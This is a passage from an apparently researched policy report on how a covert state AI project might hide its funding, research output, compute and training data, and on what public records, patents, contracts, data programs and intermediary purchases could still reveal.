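Secrecy can also make it hard for insiders to trace money. The most sensitive US programs admit only people on an approved list, so few colleagues can question an invoice. In 2026 David Rush, a former CIA official, admitted inventing classified programs to divert nearly $200 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026). The Washington Post's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold* (2026) had reported in June that investigators found gold bars worth more than $40 million in his house. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027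 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* describes a bill, partly a response to the Rush case, that would forbid intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the congressional intelligence committees.

### A secret request for AI chips

On May 22, 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy AI chips for US spy agencies. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was reprogramming $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

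The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of the Times article, explains why the agencies needed so much. They run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centers physically separate from its commercial ones. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The agencies had not budgeted for enough suitable facilities, so the CIA and NSA could not test or use those versions on their classified networks. Even if Congress paid at once, Amazon and other providers would need considerable time to build the data centers.

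Current and former officials told The Times about the request and about a classified contract that the government was still negotiating with Anthropic, including a term that would keep its model from being used on Americans' data. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, refused to discuss the chip shortage and complained about leaks. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified, which suggested that they had classified work.

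The article omitted much that an observer would want to know, including the number of chips, the locations of the data centers, each agency's share of the money and the years in which the government would spend it. It also did not identify the program that lost $800 million.

Later public documents did not supply these missing details. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mostly for defense, including $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that the request did not specify which capabilities the $5.1 billion would buy. He works for a company that sells AI planning software to the military and wants Congress to fund such software explicitly. The House intelligence bill would also significantly increase funding for access to frontier models, but ExecutiveGov gives no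 amount. An outsider cannot tell whether either measure contains part of the $9 billion.

The request soon became part of an ordinary policy debate. In a letter urging the government to secure computing capacity in advance, OpenAI cited the Times article as evidence of the problem. The White House could no longer keep the request secret, although most of the details remained hidden.

### How much AI a black budget could hold

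The $9 billion would probably stand out in the published totals if it were added in a single year. It equals 11.5 percent of the 2026 appropriation for the National Intelligence Program, which rose or fell by between $3.2 billion and $4.8 billion in each of the last three years. Spread over three years, it would add only $3 billion a year, which is less than the usual change. The $800 million moved by reprogramming need not change the total.

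On April 21, a month before the Times article, ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gave the request as $81.9 billion, the same as the previous year's. That figure may not have included the chips, or the chips may have replaced other spending.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. The secret request was about 1.2 percent of that total. The average per company was about $181 billion, compared with the $109 billion that Congress appropriated for all US intelligence. The United States could not hide spending on that scale inside its intelligence budget, nor could it hide an AI project that cost as much, relative to GDP, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

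A covert project could be much smaller, because the four companies also build data centers to serve hundreds of millions of customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly for research and development. Developers' costs have risen steeply since, but a state might settle for a system somewhat behind the best, or take a finished model from a company and pay only to adapt and run it.

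By a rough calculation, $9 billion might buy about 160,000 H100s. This assumes, from Berg and Ho's 2025 figures, that an H100's worth of computing costs about $45,000 and that about a fifth of the budget goes on things other than hardware, leaving $7.2 billion for the chips. At the rate Sastry and colleagues used, they would draw about 200 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips do more work for the same money and power, and the agencies would probably not put all their chips in one place. Still, classified appropriations can hide the payment much more easily than they can hide the buildings and power lines it pays for. The same is true of the supercomputers that US national laboratories buy for classified work.

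### Chinese money outside the defense budget

China publishes its total defense budget with few details, and outside researchers believe the total leaves out a lot of military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adds spending on the paramilitary police and some military research when it estimates the real total. The state funds part of that research through a separate agency for the defense industry.

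China's official military budget for 2024 was about $230 billion, while SIPRI estimated that it spent $314 billion. The US Defense Department's estimate was between $330 billion and $450 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, put the figure for 2022 at $711 billion. Much of the gap between her estimate and the others comes from her adjustment for lower Chinese wages and prices. The adjustment helps compare how much military strength each country buys, but it does not mean that hundreds of billions of dollars are missing from the accounts.

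Even the Defense Department's estimate of Chinese spending has a range of $120 billion, more than 13 times the American chip request. An outsider therefore cannot detect a covert AI project about the size of that request by subtracting known Chinese spending from an estimated total.

Chinese government guidance funds make state support harder to identify in accounts because it appears as an investment instead of a grant or a purchase. A ministry or local government puts some money into a fund and attracts more from state companies, banks and private investors, and the fund buys shares in firms that serve the government's industrial plans. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021) counts 1,741 funds as of early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). The funds had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan, so adding up the announced targets would give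 more than twice the amount raised.

One of the newer funds, specifically for AI, started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), close to the size of the American request. Unlike that request, the fund appeared in China's company register, along with its capital. Anyone who still has access to the register can also see which firms the fund has invested in, but not what those firms did with the money.

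These funds are mainly a tool of industrial policy, and many of the companies they support have no connection to weapons. State investment and military contracts are both too common among Chinese technology firms to be much evidence of a covert project. But if a state-funded firm buys chips abroad, its payments may pass through foreign banks that check for suspicious transfers.

### A data center that borrows its own money

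Private companies often finance a large building through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own or finance one project. The vehicle borrows the money and repays it from the rent. If the project fails, the lenders generally cannot claim the sponsoring company's other property unless it has given them a guarantee.

In October 2025, Meta used this method for Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana with an expected development cost of $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of a joint venture that owns the site, and Meta kept 20 percent. A vehicle called Beignet Investor LLC sold about $27 billion of bonds to large investors. Meta rents the data center under four-year leases with options to extend. Meta judged that it does not control the venture under the accounting rules, so it does not report the bonds as its own debt.

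Meta could leave after four years, but the bonds run until 2049. To reassure investors, Meta promised to make a payment if it left during the first 16 years of operation and the property had fallen below an agreed value. Without Meta's backing, Beignet would have been a new company with no income and a half-finished building, and few investors would have lent it billions of dollars.

A lender that depends on one building and one tenant usually requires detailed documents:

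| Document | What the lender learns | Who else can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and guarantee | Who will pay the rent and cover losses | Rating agencies; shareholders may see a summary |
| Engineer's report | Whether the builder can finish and power the site | Other lenders |
| Credit rating report | How likely the borrower is to repay | Investors, and often the public in shorter form |
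| Mortgage or security filing | Which property the lender can claim | Anyone who searches the public records |
| Ownership records | Who controls the borrower | Bank regulators and investigators |

Special-purpose vehicles hide less than their unfamiliar names suggest. Meta itself announced the Hyperion deal, and the rating agency S&P published its reasons for rating Beignet's bonds A+. A sponsor that wanted secrecy could ask lenders to sign nondisclosure agreements, but dozens of bankers, lawyers and engineers would still learn the tenant's name.

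A sponsor with enough cash, or a state that orders one of its own banks to lend, can avoid outside lenders. Outside investors' paperwork is most useful for identifying private projects that their owners can't afford alone. If an unknown company borrows billions of dollars at a low interest rate, an observer can infer that somebody much richer has promised to pay.

### Contracts that surface in court

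Some government spending becomes public when a journalist sues for the contract. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency withholds them. The news site The Intercept sued under this law and obtained more than 400 pages about the Defense Department's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), published that September, describes the documents.

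The companies had signed the contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. The announcements gave few details of the work. The documents showed that all four agreements provided for the companies and the military to exchange information. The documents also included a contract for using OpenAI's technology on classified networks. Many pages were heavily redacted, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

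Even a released contract can leave its terms in doubt. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely refuse a military request. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

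The lawsuit benefited from public announcements that a covert project would not make. The government and the companies had announced the deals in 2025, so The Intercept knew which contracts to request. Agencies can lawfully withhold classified information, and in sensitive cases they can refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

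## Moving research into classified publication

A scientific paper describes what researchers did and how, whereas a contract shows only what a customer hopes to get. The sponsor of a covert project therefore has good reason to keep its scientists' papers from the public. But it can't simply forbid them to write, because teams in a large program need to read about each other's results. Several governments let scientists publish for a small, approved audience instead.

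### Journals and conferences for cleared readers

The NSA started an internal technical journal in 1956 and has since declassified many of its articles. In the 2010s, US intelligence agencies created the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, whose reviewers have security clearances and assess classified papers. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California can write classified theses. Rules China issued in 2016 also provide for secret theses, which universities keep out of public databases until officials declassify them.

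Conferences can also be closed. The US armed forces and NASA, for example, hold meetings on rocket propulsion that admit only US citizens from approved organizations.

Classified journals and meetings give scientists readers, criticism and something to show a promotion committee. An outsider may know that the journal or meeting exists but cannot read the papers. But when many specialists in one field stop publishing openly at about the same time, that can be a warning sign.

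### Secret patents

An inventor who wants a US patent has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication.

Patent office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the last version the public can read dates from 1971 and included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. If an application matches, the office sends it to a defense agency. If the agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner issues a secrecy order.

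USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* explains that a patent secrecy order applies to the invention itself, so the inventor cannot describe it in a journal. Without a permit, the inventor cannot tell employees who did not already know about it. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. One application for a code machine, filed in 1936, stayed secret until 2000.

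The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures up to 2024. The 2025 figures come from two weaker sources, the unsigned web article *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and the patent video *Your patent sucks*. Both give the same total, which equals the 2024 figure plus the new orders minus the rescissions.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
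|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The jump in 2024 may not mean that secret research grew. Of that year's 356 new orders, 145 were of a type that covers export-controlled technology and lets the inventor apply for patents in certain allied countries. Only 94 were of the main type for classified work. The figures also don't describe the inventions, so outsiders can't tell how many involved AI.

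Secrecy orders sometimes come too late to keep an invention secret, because an inventor may describe it publicly and apply for a patent up to a year later. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in the law made this easier, especially for disclosures abroad. A covert AI project can avoid this problem by not applying for patents.

China has a separate system of defense patents. A military-run office examines the applications and announces the patents only in an internal gazette. Under regulations from 2004, top-secret inventions cannot receive even a defense patent. In 2017 the office released information on 2,346 declassified patents, its first bulk release, so that civilian companies could use them. Outside analysts could then read about those inventions too, but often years after the work.

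### Papers that companies hold back

AI companies restrict publication even without government orders. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to get approval from more colleagues before publishing. That October, The Information reported that Meta had added another review for papers from FAIR, a research group that had been known for publishing freely.

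In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it generally did not publish work that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training hardware and training methods out of the model's technical report that year, citing both competition and safety.

An embargo like DeepMind's makes published papers less useful for early warning, because the work they describe was finished at least six months earlier.

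### Closing the databases

A government can also let its scientists publish at home but stop foreigners from reading the results. China has tightened foreign access to many kinds of data since about 2021, when its Data Security Law took effect. In March 2023, CNKI, the country's largest academic database, told foreign universities that they would lose access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks from April 1. CNKI cited new rules on sending data abroad. Foreign subscribers could still read most of its journals.

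Company databases such as Qichacha had already restricted foreign users, and Wind, a financial data provider, cut off some foreign clients. Outsiders have also lost access to procurement records, including the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that research by American think tanks had helped prompt the restrictions. Some of this research, including CSET's, had used public Chinese sources to study military purchases and technology. If so, the analysts lost their sources partly because their work had shown how useful those sources were.

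The theses may be the greatest loss for anyone studying Chinese laboratories, because they are usually longer than journal articles and often name the supervisor, the grant and the equipment. Joske exposed cover institutes by comparing what scientists had written in Chinese and English, which is much harder when the writings in one language are unavailable.

In July 2023, a revised Chinese counterespionage law began to cover documents and data related to national security, which made it riskier for colleagues in China to run searches for foreign analysts. A foreign intelligence service can probably still get into a database that thousands of Chinese universities and companies use, so the restrictions mostly hurt open-source observers.

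Closing a database to foreign readers harms science much less than classifying its contents, since Chinese researchers can still read and criticize each other's work. For the same reason, such a closure is poor evidence of a covert project. The restrictions on CNKI, for example, covered theses on medieval poetry as well as machine learning.

### The exascale computers missing from the TOP500

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Operators enter a machine by running the Linpack benchmark, which solves a very large set of linear equations, and submitting the result. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*, China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States added several Chinese supercomputing organizations to the Entity List. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's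 New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017 and adds that even China's own ranking leaves out its most powerful computers.

Fear of further sanctions is the usual explanation for the halt in Chinese submissions to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. A scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has said Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit.

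Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, still appeared in papers that Chinese teams submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Both were exascale computers, which can do at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second (one exaflop). A team won the prize in 2021 for simulating a quantum circuit on OceanLight. To show how well its program used the machine, the team had to report the program's speed and the number of processors it ran on.

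Outsiders could work out much of the rest. Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, collects the published details: about 107,520 processors, each running at 2.25 billion cycles a second. Each processor has 384 main computing cores, and a core can do 16 high-precision operations per cycle. The machine's theoretical peak is therefore roughly

107,520 × 384 × 16 × 2.25 billion ≈ 1.49 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

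This is about 14 percent more than the 1.3 exaflops that David Kahaner, who runs an organization that follows Asian technology, gave in a 2021 talk described in Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. Observers were less sure about Tianhe-3. An earlier report had put its peak at 1.3 exaflops, and Kahaner put it at 1.7. In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Dongarra said that without benchmark results, the performance of both machines "remains a mystery". The papers also did not establish where OceanLight was, and Lockwood places it only "maybe" in Qingdao.

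The Chinese government may not have considered the papers a failure. The Next Platform suggests that China was eager to show its machines doing real scientific work, and that the prize let it gain recognition without publishing full specifications. If officials approved the papers for this reason, they were hiding the machines' ranking rather than their existence. A project trying to hide its computer's existence would presumably not have let the team enter.

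In June 2026 China returned to the TOP500 ranking with LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen that took first place at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counts it among five publicly verified exascale computers, so OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remain unverified. LineShine has no graphics processors, and Tom's Hardware does not consider it a leading machine for training AI. Companies also rarely submit their AI clusters to the TOP500, so a cluster's absence from the list is little reason for suspicion.

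### Weapons scientists who named their chips

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, has been on the Entity List since 1997. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, Lin and Strumpf (2023) found at least 34 of the academy's papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American chips. Procurement documents showed that the academy had bought such chips from resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020.

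Nuclear experts told the Journal that the research in at least seven of the papers could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of these were about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers produce small fusion reactions similar to those in a thermonuclear weapon. Countries that no longer test nuclear weapons use such experiments to improve their computer models of the weapons. One paper, published in March 2022, named an Intel Core i7-7800X processor and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

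That graphics card was a consumer product for video games. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) says it contains the same basic chip as one of Nvidia's data-center products, but a few gaming cards do not provide the computing power of a supercomputer. Fusion research also has civilian uses. The papers showed that the academy used restricted American products, but not how many it had or who had sold them.

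The authors had an ordinary reason to name their hardware. When physicists report that a simulation took three hours, readers need to know what it ran on to judge whether that is fast. A censor checking the paper for weapons secrets might see no harm in the name of a graphics card, but someone enforcing export controls would see possible evidence of a violation.

### Credit and outside review

Both cases happened because scientists wanted credit from outside their institutions. A prize committee cannot judge a record-breaking calculation without knowing what machine performed it, and other physicists cannot compare simulation methods without similar details. Institutions also benefit, because a prize or publication in a respected journal gives a laboratory's claims more weight than a press release.

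Publishing in a journal can lead a company to disclose details of its hardware and costs, as DeepSeek did in *Nature*. In September 2025, the journal published a peer-reviewed paper on the company's R1 model. According to Reuters, the paper said that training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The figure excluded the cost of developing the model R1 was built on. In a supplementary document, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia A100s, which it had used in preparatory work. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until the United States restricted them in 2022, so owning them did not prove a violation of export controls. Outsiders had argued for months about DeepSeek's hardware, and the company's disclosures settled part of that argument.

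### What closed publication costs a project

Researchers who cannot publish find it harder to get their next job. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer. Papers in a classified journal help only with employers whose staff can read them. To compensate, a state can offer money or privileges, as the Soviet Union did in its closed cities, or let scientists also publish harmless work. Either may be enough for some recruits, but the best-known researchers have the most to give up.

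Classifying research also cuts a project off from people who would find its mistakes. A reader spotted the error in Grimes's leak formula within three days of publication. Secret work can go much longer without such a reader. In the early 1990s the NSA designed Clipper, an encryption system that was supposed to let the police decode calls when they had legal authority, and kept its algorithm classified. The NSA had many excellent mathematicians, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw by experimenting with a device that used the system. Users could stop the police from decoding their calls by forging a data field. The field's checksum had only 16 bits, so a random forgery had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a forger could keep trying until one did.

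Secrecy can also leave good ideas unused. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency did little with it. American academics reinvented and published it a few years later, and others built much of the internet's security on their work. GCHQ revealed only in 1997 that its mathematicians had been first.

Isolation does not always stop a program, however. Hecker (2026) writes that Chinese nuclear scientists had little contact with the West, and that they were mostly limited to working with Soviet and Eastern Bloc colleagues until China and the Soviet Union fell out. China still tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Its scientists could read foreign journals even when they could not publish in them.

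A covert AI project could take ideas from public papers while publishing none of its own, though it would miss outside criticism of its work. Public papers become less useful as companies hold back more of their best research, because the project then has to rediscover methods that its competitors already have.

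## Training data that the state already holds

Companies get much of their training data from outsiders, who may notice the collection, ask for payment or talk about the work. A government running a covert AI project can avoid many of these outsiders by training models on its own files and recordings.

### What data collection normally leaves behind

Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, appear in the server logs of the websites they visit, and many identify their operator by name. A developer can leave a much smaller trace by downloading pages that someone else has already crawled. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, offers billions of them for free.

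Licensing deals are easier to find, because sellers like to tell investors about new income. Before its stock market launch in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million. Unlicensed copying can also become public. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a US judge wrote in 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

The people who label data or write example answers see the material and sometimes learn whose model it is for. In January 2023, Time magazine published accounts from workers in Kenya who had labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts with their employer were worth about $200,000, so even a small labeling job can produce witnesses.

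### What changes when the state supplies the data

A ministry can give a laboratory access to its archive through an internal order, without a sale that anyone would announce. Different kinds of state data replace different purchases and leave different traces:

| State source | Useful for | Deal it can replace | Traces that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government files | Language, translation, analysis | Licenses for text | Contracts for scanning and cleaning |
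| Surveillance cameras | Recognizing and tracking people | Purchases of images and video | Tenders for cameras and storage |
| State media archives | Language and speech | Licenses from publishers and broadcasters | Work to transcribe and sort old material |
| Telecom operators | Patterns of movement and communication | Purchases from data brokers | Equipment and staff for transferring records |
| Military sensors | Finding and identifying targets | Purchases of satellite images | The sensors themselves, and cleared labelers |

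The amount of storage in use is a useful sign of training on video but a poor sign of training on text. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four bytes per token, that text would take up about 150 terabytes and fit on eight large hard drives, whereas a city's camera recordings can fill thousands.

Labeling is harder to avoid because only some state data already has labels, such as identity photographs with names attached. Somebody has to mark the vehicles in drone footage or correct a model's translations. A government can assign soldiers or civil servants to do this without advertising jobs, but then more people know about the work and could talk.

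### China's national data program

China's government officially treats data as a factor of production, like land or labor. In 2023 it established the National Data Administration to develop a national data market. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the system.

Local governments publish some data freely and authorize particular companies to develop products from other data, sometimes with exclusive rights. By 2025 local and provincial governments had put 478,205 open datasets on 257 platforms. The rules give companies rights to hold, process and use data but do not settle who owns it.

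The National Data Administration also works with 26 ministries to build datasets for training AI. In September 2025 its director reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality" datasets (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,565 petabytes at the end of June 2026. By late August it was more than 1,815 petabytes in over 126,000 datasets, according to GDN Online (2026). In those two months the volume grew by about 16 percent but the number of datasets by only 5 percent, perhaps because much of the new material was video or other large files.

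Seven Chinese cities, including Chengdu and Hefei, ran the first official pilot programs for data labeling. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports that the expansion will bring the total to 39. Private companies also have labeling centers. Baidu's centers employ thousands of people, so a few hundred working on a covert project could go unnoticed.

The government's efforts to sell data have also created new records. A buyer on an official data exchange has to register, usually as a company with a named legal representative. Official exchanges handled or registered about 20 percent of data transactions in 2024, up from less than 5 percent in 2021. But most data is still traded through private agreements, and outsiders may not be able to see the exchanges' records. The commission's researcher could not open what appeared to be the websites of many exchanges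 and suspected that China was blocking foreign visitors.

Since 2024, Chinese companies have also been able to list data as an asset on their balance sheets. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had reported data worth 3.8 billion yuan ($560 million), and some of the largest holdings belonged to telecom operators and iFlytek. These entries show investors that a company has valuable data, but not what the data contains or who has trained a model on it.

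The official volumes are a poor guide to quality. As of 2023, 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete, and the exchanges often list duplicate or poor datasets. Large technology companies are reluctant to share their own data. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026) treats data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, which suggests that the government does not already hold all the training data it needs.

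### What police contracts did for facial-recognition firms

A firm can also get state data by working for the state. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether Chinese facial-recognition firms produced more commercial software after police contracts gave them access to surveillance video.

They identified 7,837 such firms and searched for their names in almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. At least 1,095 of the firms had won a contract. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

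The economists could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from earlier purchases of high-resolution cameras. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture (an administrative area below the province) had more cameras per person than the median when it awarded the contract, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They measured the firms' output by counting the new software products and major upgrades that firms had to register with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They then trained a language model on 13,000 hand-labeled examples to sort these into commercial, government and general products.

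The study used a triple-differences design, which compares firms before and after their first police contract and then compares the change between the two kinds of contract. In simplified form,

effect of data = (after − before, data-rich) − (after − before, data-scarce)

If firms with data-rich contracts released five more products than before, and firms with data-scarce contracts released three more, the estimated effect of the additional data would be two products. Comparing two groups of police contractors is better than comparing contractors with other firms, because any police contract can bring money, prestige and political connections.

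The actual estimate was also around two additional commercial products over three years. The firms produced more government software as well, so the police work had not simply displaced their commercial work. Before the contracts, the two groups had released software at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the police gave the data-rich contracts to firms that were already growing faster.

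Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations, including access to capital and connections with local governments, and concluded that these did not account for the result. However, the number of cameras only indirectly measures the data a firm received, and the number of products does not measure their quality. The language model's median accuracy at identifying the intended customer was only 72 percent. Facial recognition also depends unusually heavily on the kind of data police collect, so the result may not apply to a general-purpose model.

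An observer could easily misread these contracts, because the firm appears in the records as a seller and no purchase of training data is listed. The economists still worked out which firms probably had the most data by combining police contracts with camera purchases. They found most of the firms through Tianyancha, one of the company databases that later restricted access from abroad, so foreign researchers would find the study harder to repeat.

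### Classified data in the United States

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where companies could train models on classified data (summarized in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). Models on classified networks could already read secret documents to answer questions, but were not trained on them. Under the plan, a company would put a copy of its model in an accredited data center and train it there on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

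The plan would remove nearly all the usual traces of acquiring data, because the customer would supply the data and the training would happen at a secure site. Reporters learned of the plan from a defense official.

The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Since then, no one has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. Most announcements have been about using models rather than training them. In May, the department agreed with eight companies to put their AI on secret and more highly classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms.

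Vincent also describes "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. Tuning can mean further training or changing a model's instructions or safeguards. Vincent does not specify what data the companies used, so the label is weak evidence that the March plan has gone ahead.

Training on secret files also creates a security problem. People with the same clearance may not be allowed to read the same files, and a model trained on all of them could reveal a file's contents to someone without permission to read it. Fortune (2026) describes companies that are trying to solve this problem for the Pentagon and other customers with confidential data. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of users, but each model would learn from less data.

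Much of the data is also hard to use. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning offices could not share it. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Someone would have to scan them before a model could learn from them.

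### What state archives lack

If the Pentagon scanned its whole backlog of 140 million pages, at 500 words a page, it would have 70 billion words, or about 93 billion tokens. That is about 0.26 percent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3. A hundred archives of the same size would supply only about a quarter of the total.

China's national datasets total 1,815 petabytes, about 12,000 times the size of Qwen3's training text, but their size is a poor measure of how much a model could learn from them. An hour of compressed high-definition video can take up two gigabytes, as much as 300 million words of plain English, yet a model learns far less about law or chemistry from street-camera footage than from books. The national total also covers data from many industries and institutions, and a single developer may not be able to use all of it.

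State data is most valuable where nobody sells a substitute. A navy may have decades of submarine recordings, and a police force may have millions of labeled images of faces. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that such specialized data has also become more important commercially, because frontier developers have already used most of the open web. A state could therefore gain an advantage from a fairly small collection if its competitors had nothing like it.

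A general-purpose model also needs large amounts of code, scientific writing and ordinary text. Government archives contain some of each, but most of the world's code and scientific writing comes from elsewhere. A covert project can copy much of this from public websites and existing archives, and a state can shield the project from copyright lawsuits. Combining public and secret data leaves far fewer traces than a commercial developer's data purchases do.

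Expert feedback is harder to replace. A developer that wants a model to diagnose illnesses or write reliable software may pay doctors and programmers to write difficult questions and grade the model's answers. A state can ask its own hospitals and universities to provide them, but colleagues may notice the time they spend on this work.

### Replacing people and purchases with other models

Developers can reduce their need for both experts and purchased data by training on synthetic data, which a computer generates. For example, a developer can have a model write fifty solutions to a programming problem, then train the model on those that pass an automatic test. The developer doesn't have to buy the solutions or hire a programmer to grade them.

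Model-generated training data works best when a computer can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming. It is less reliable for diplomatic analysis or medical diagnosis, where a model may repeat its own mistakes in thousands of examples. Generating and testing many answers also requires extra compute, so a project that uses this method to avoid buying data may need more chips.

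Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. In 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to help prepare about 800,000 examples, then used those examples to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The smaller models had already learned language from much larger datasets, so they did not have to learn everything from the 800,000 examples.

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that distillation greatly reduces the data and compute a competitor needs, and that it is a major reason Chinese models have caught up with American ones. On one public leaderboard, the gap between the best models from each country shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index. But Chinese developers also improved their own methods in that time, and the leaderboard does not show how much of the change came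 from distillation.

Distillation can leave a trace with the company whose model is copied. If the model is available only through the company's servers, the copier has to send it many questions, and the company can look for unusual patterns in account activity. A copier who downloads a model with published weights avoids this trace, but is limited by the quality of the published models and needs enough chips to run them.

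## Buying through intermediaries, and how networks are traced

A covert project can copy text and code for almost nothing, but it has to get its chips from a supplier. If the supplier or its government would refuse the sale, the real buyer can use a cutout, an intermediary that places the order in its own name. Weapons programs have bought equipment this way for decades. Such a purchase usually also involves a bank and a freight company, which both keep records.

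### The telexes behind Sharif University

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Iran's Physics Research Center ordered equipment from foreign suppliers by telex, a network for sending typed messages. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, later obtained about 1,600 of these messages. Albright and Brannan conclude in *The Physics Research Center Telexes* that the center managed a secret military nuclear program alongside Iran's civilian one.

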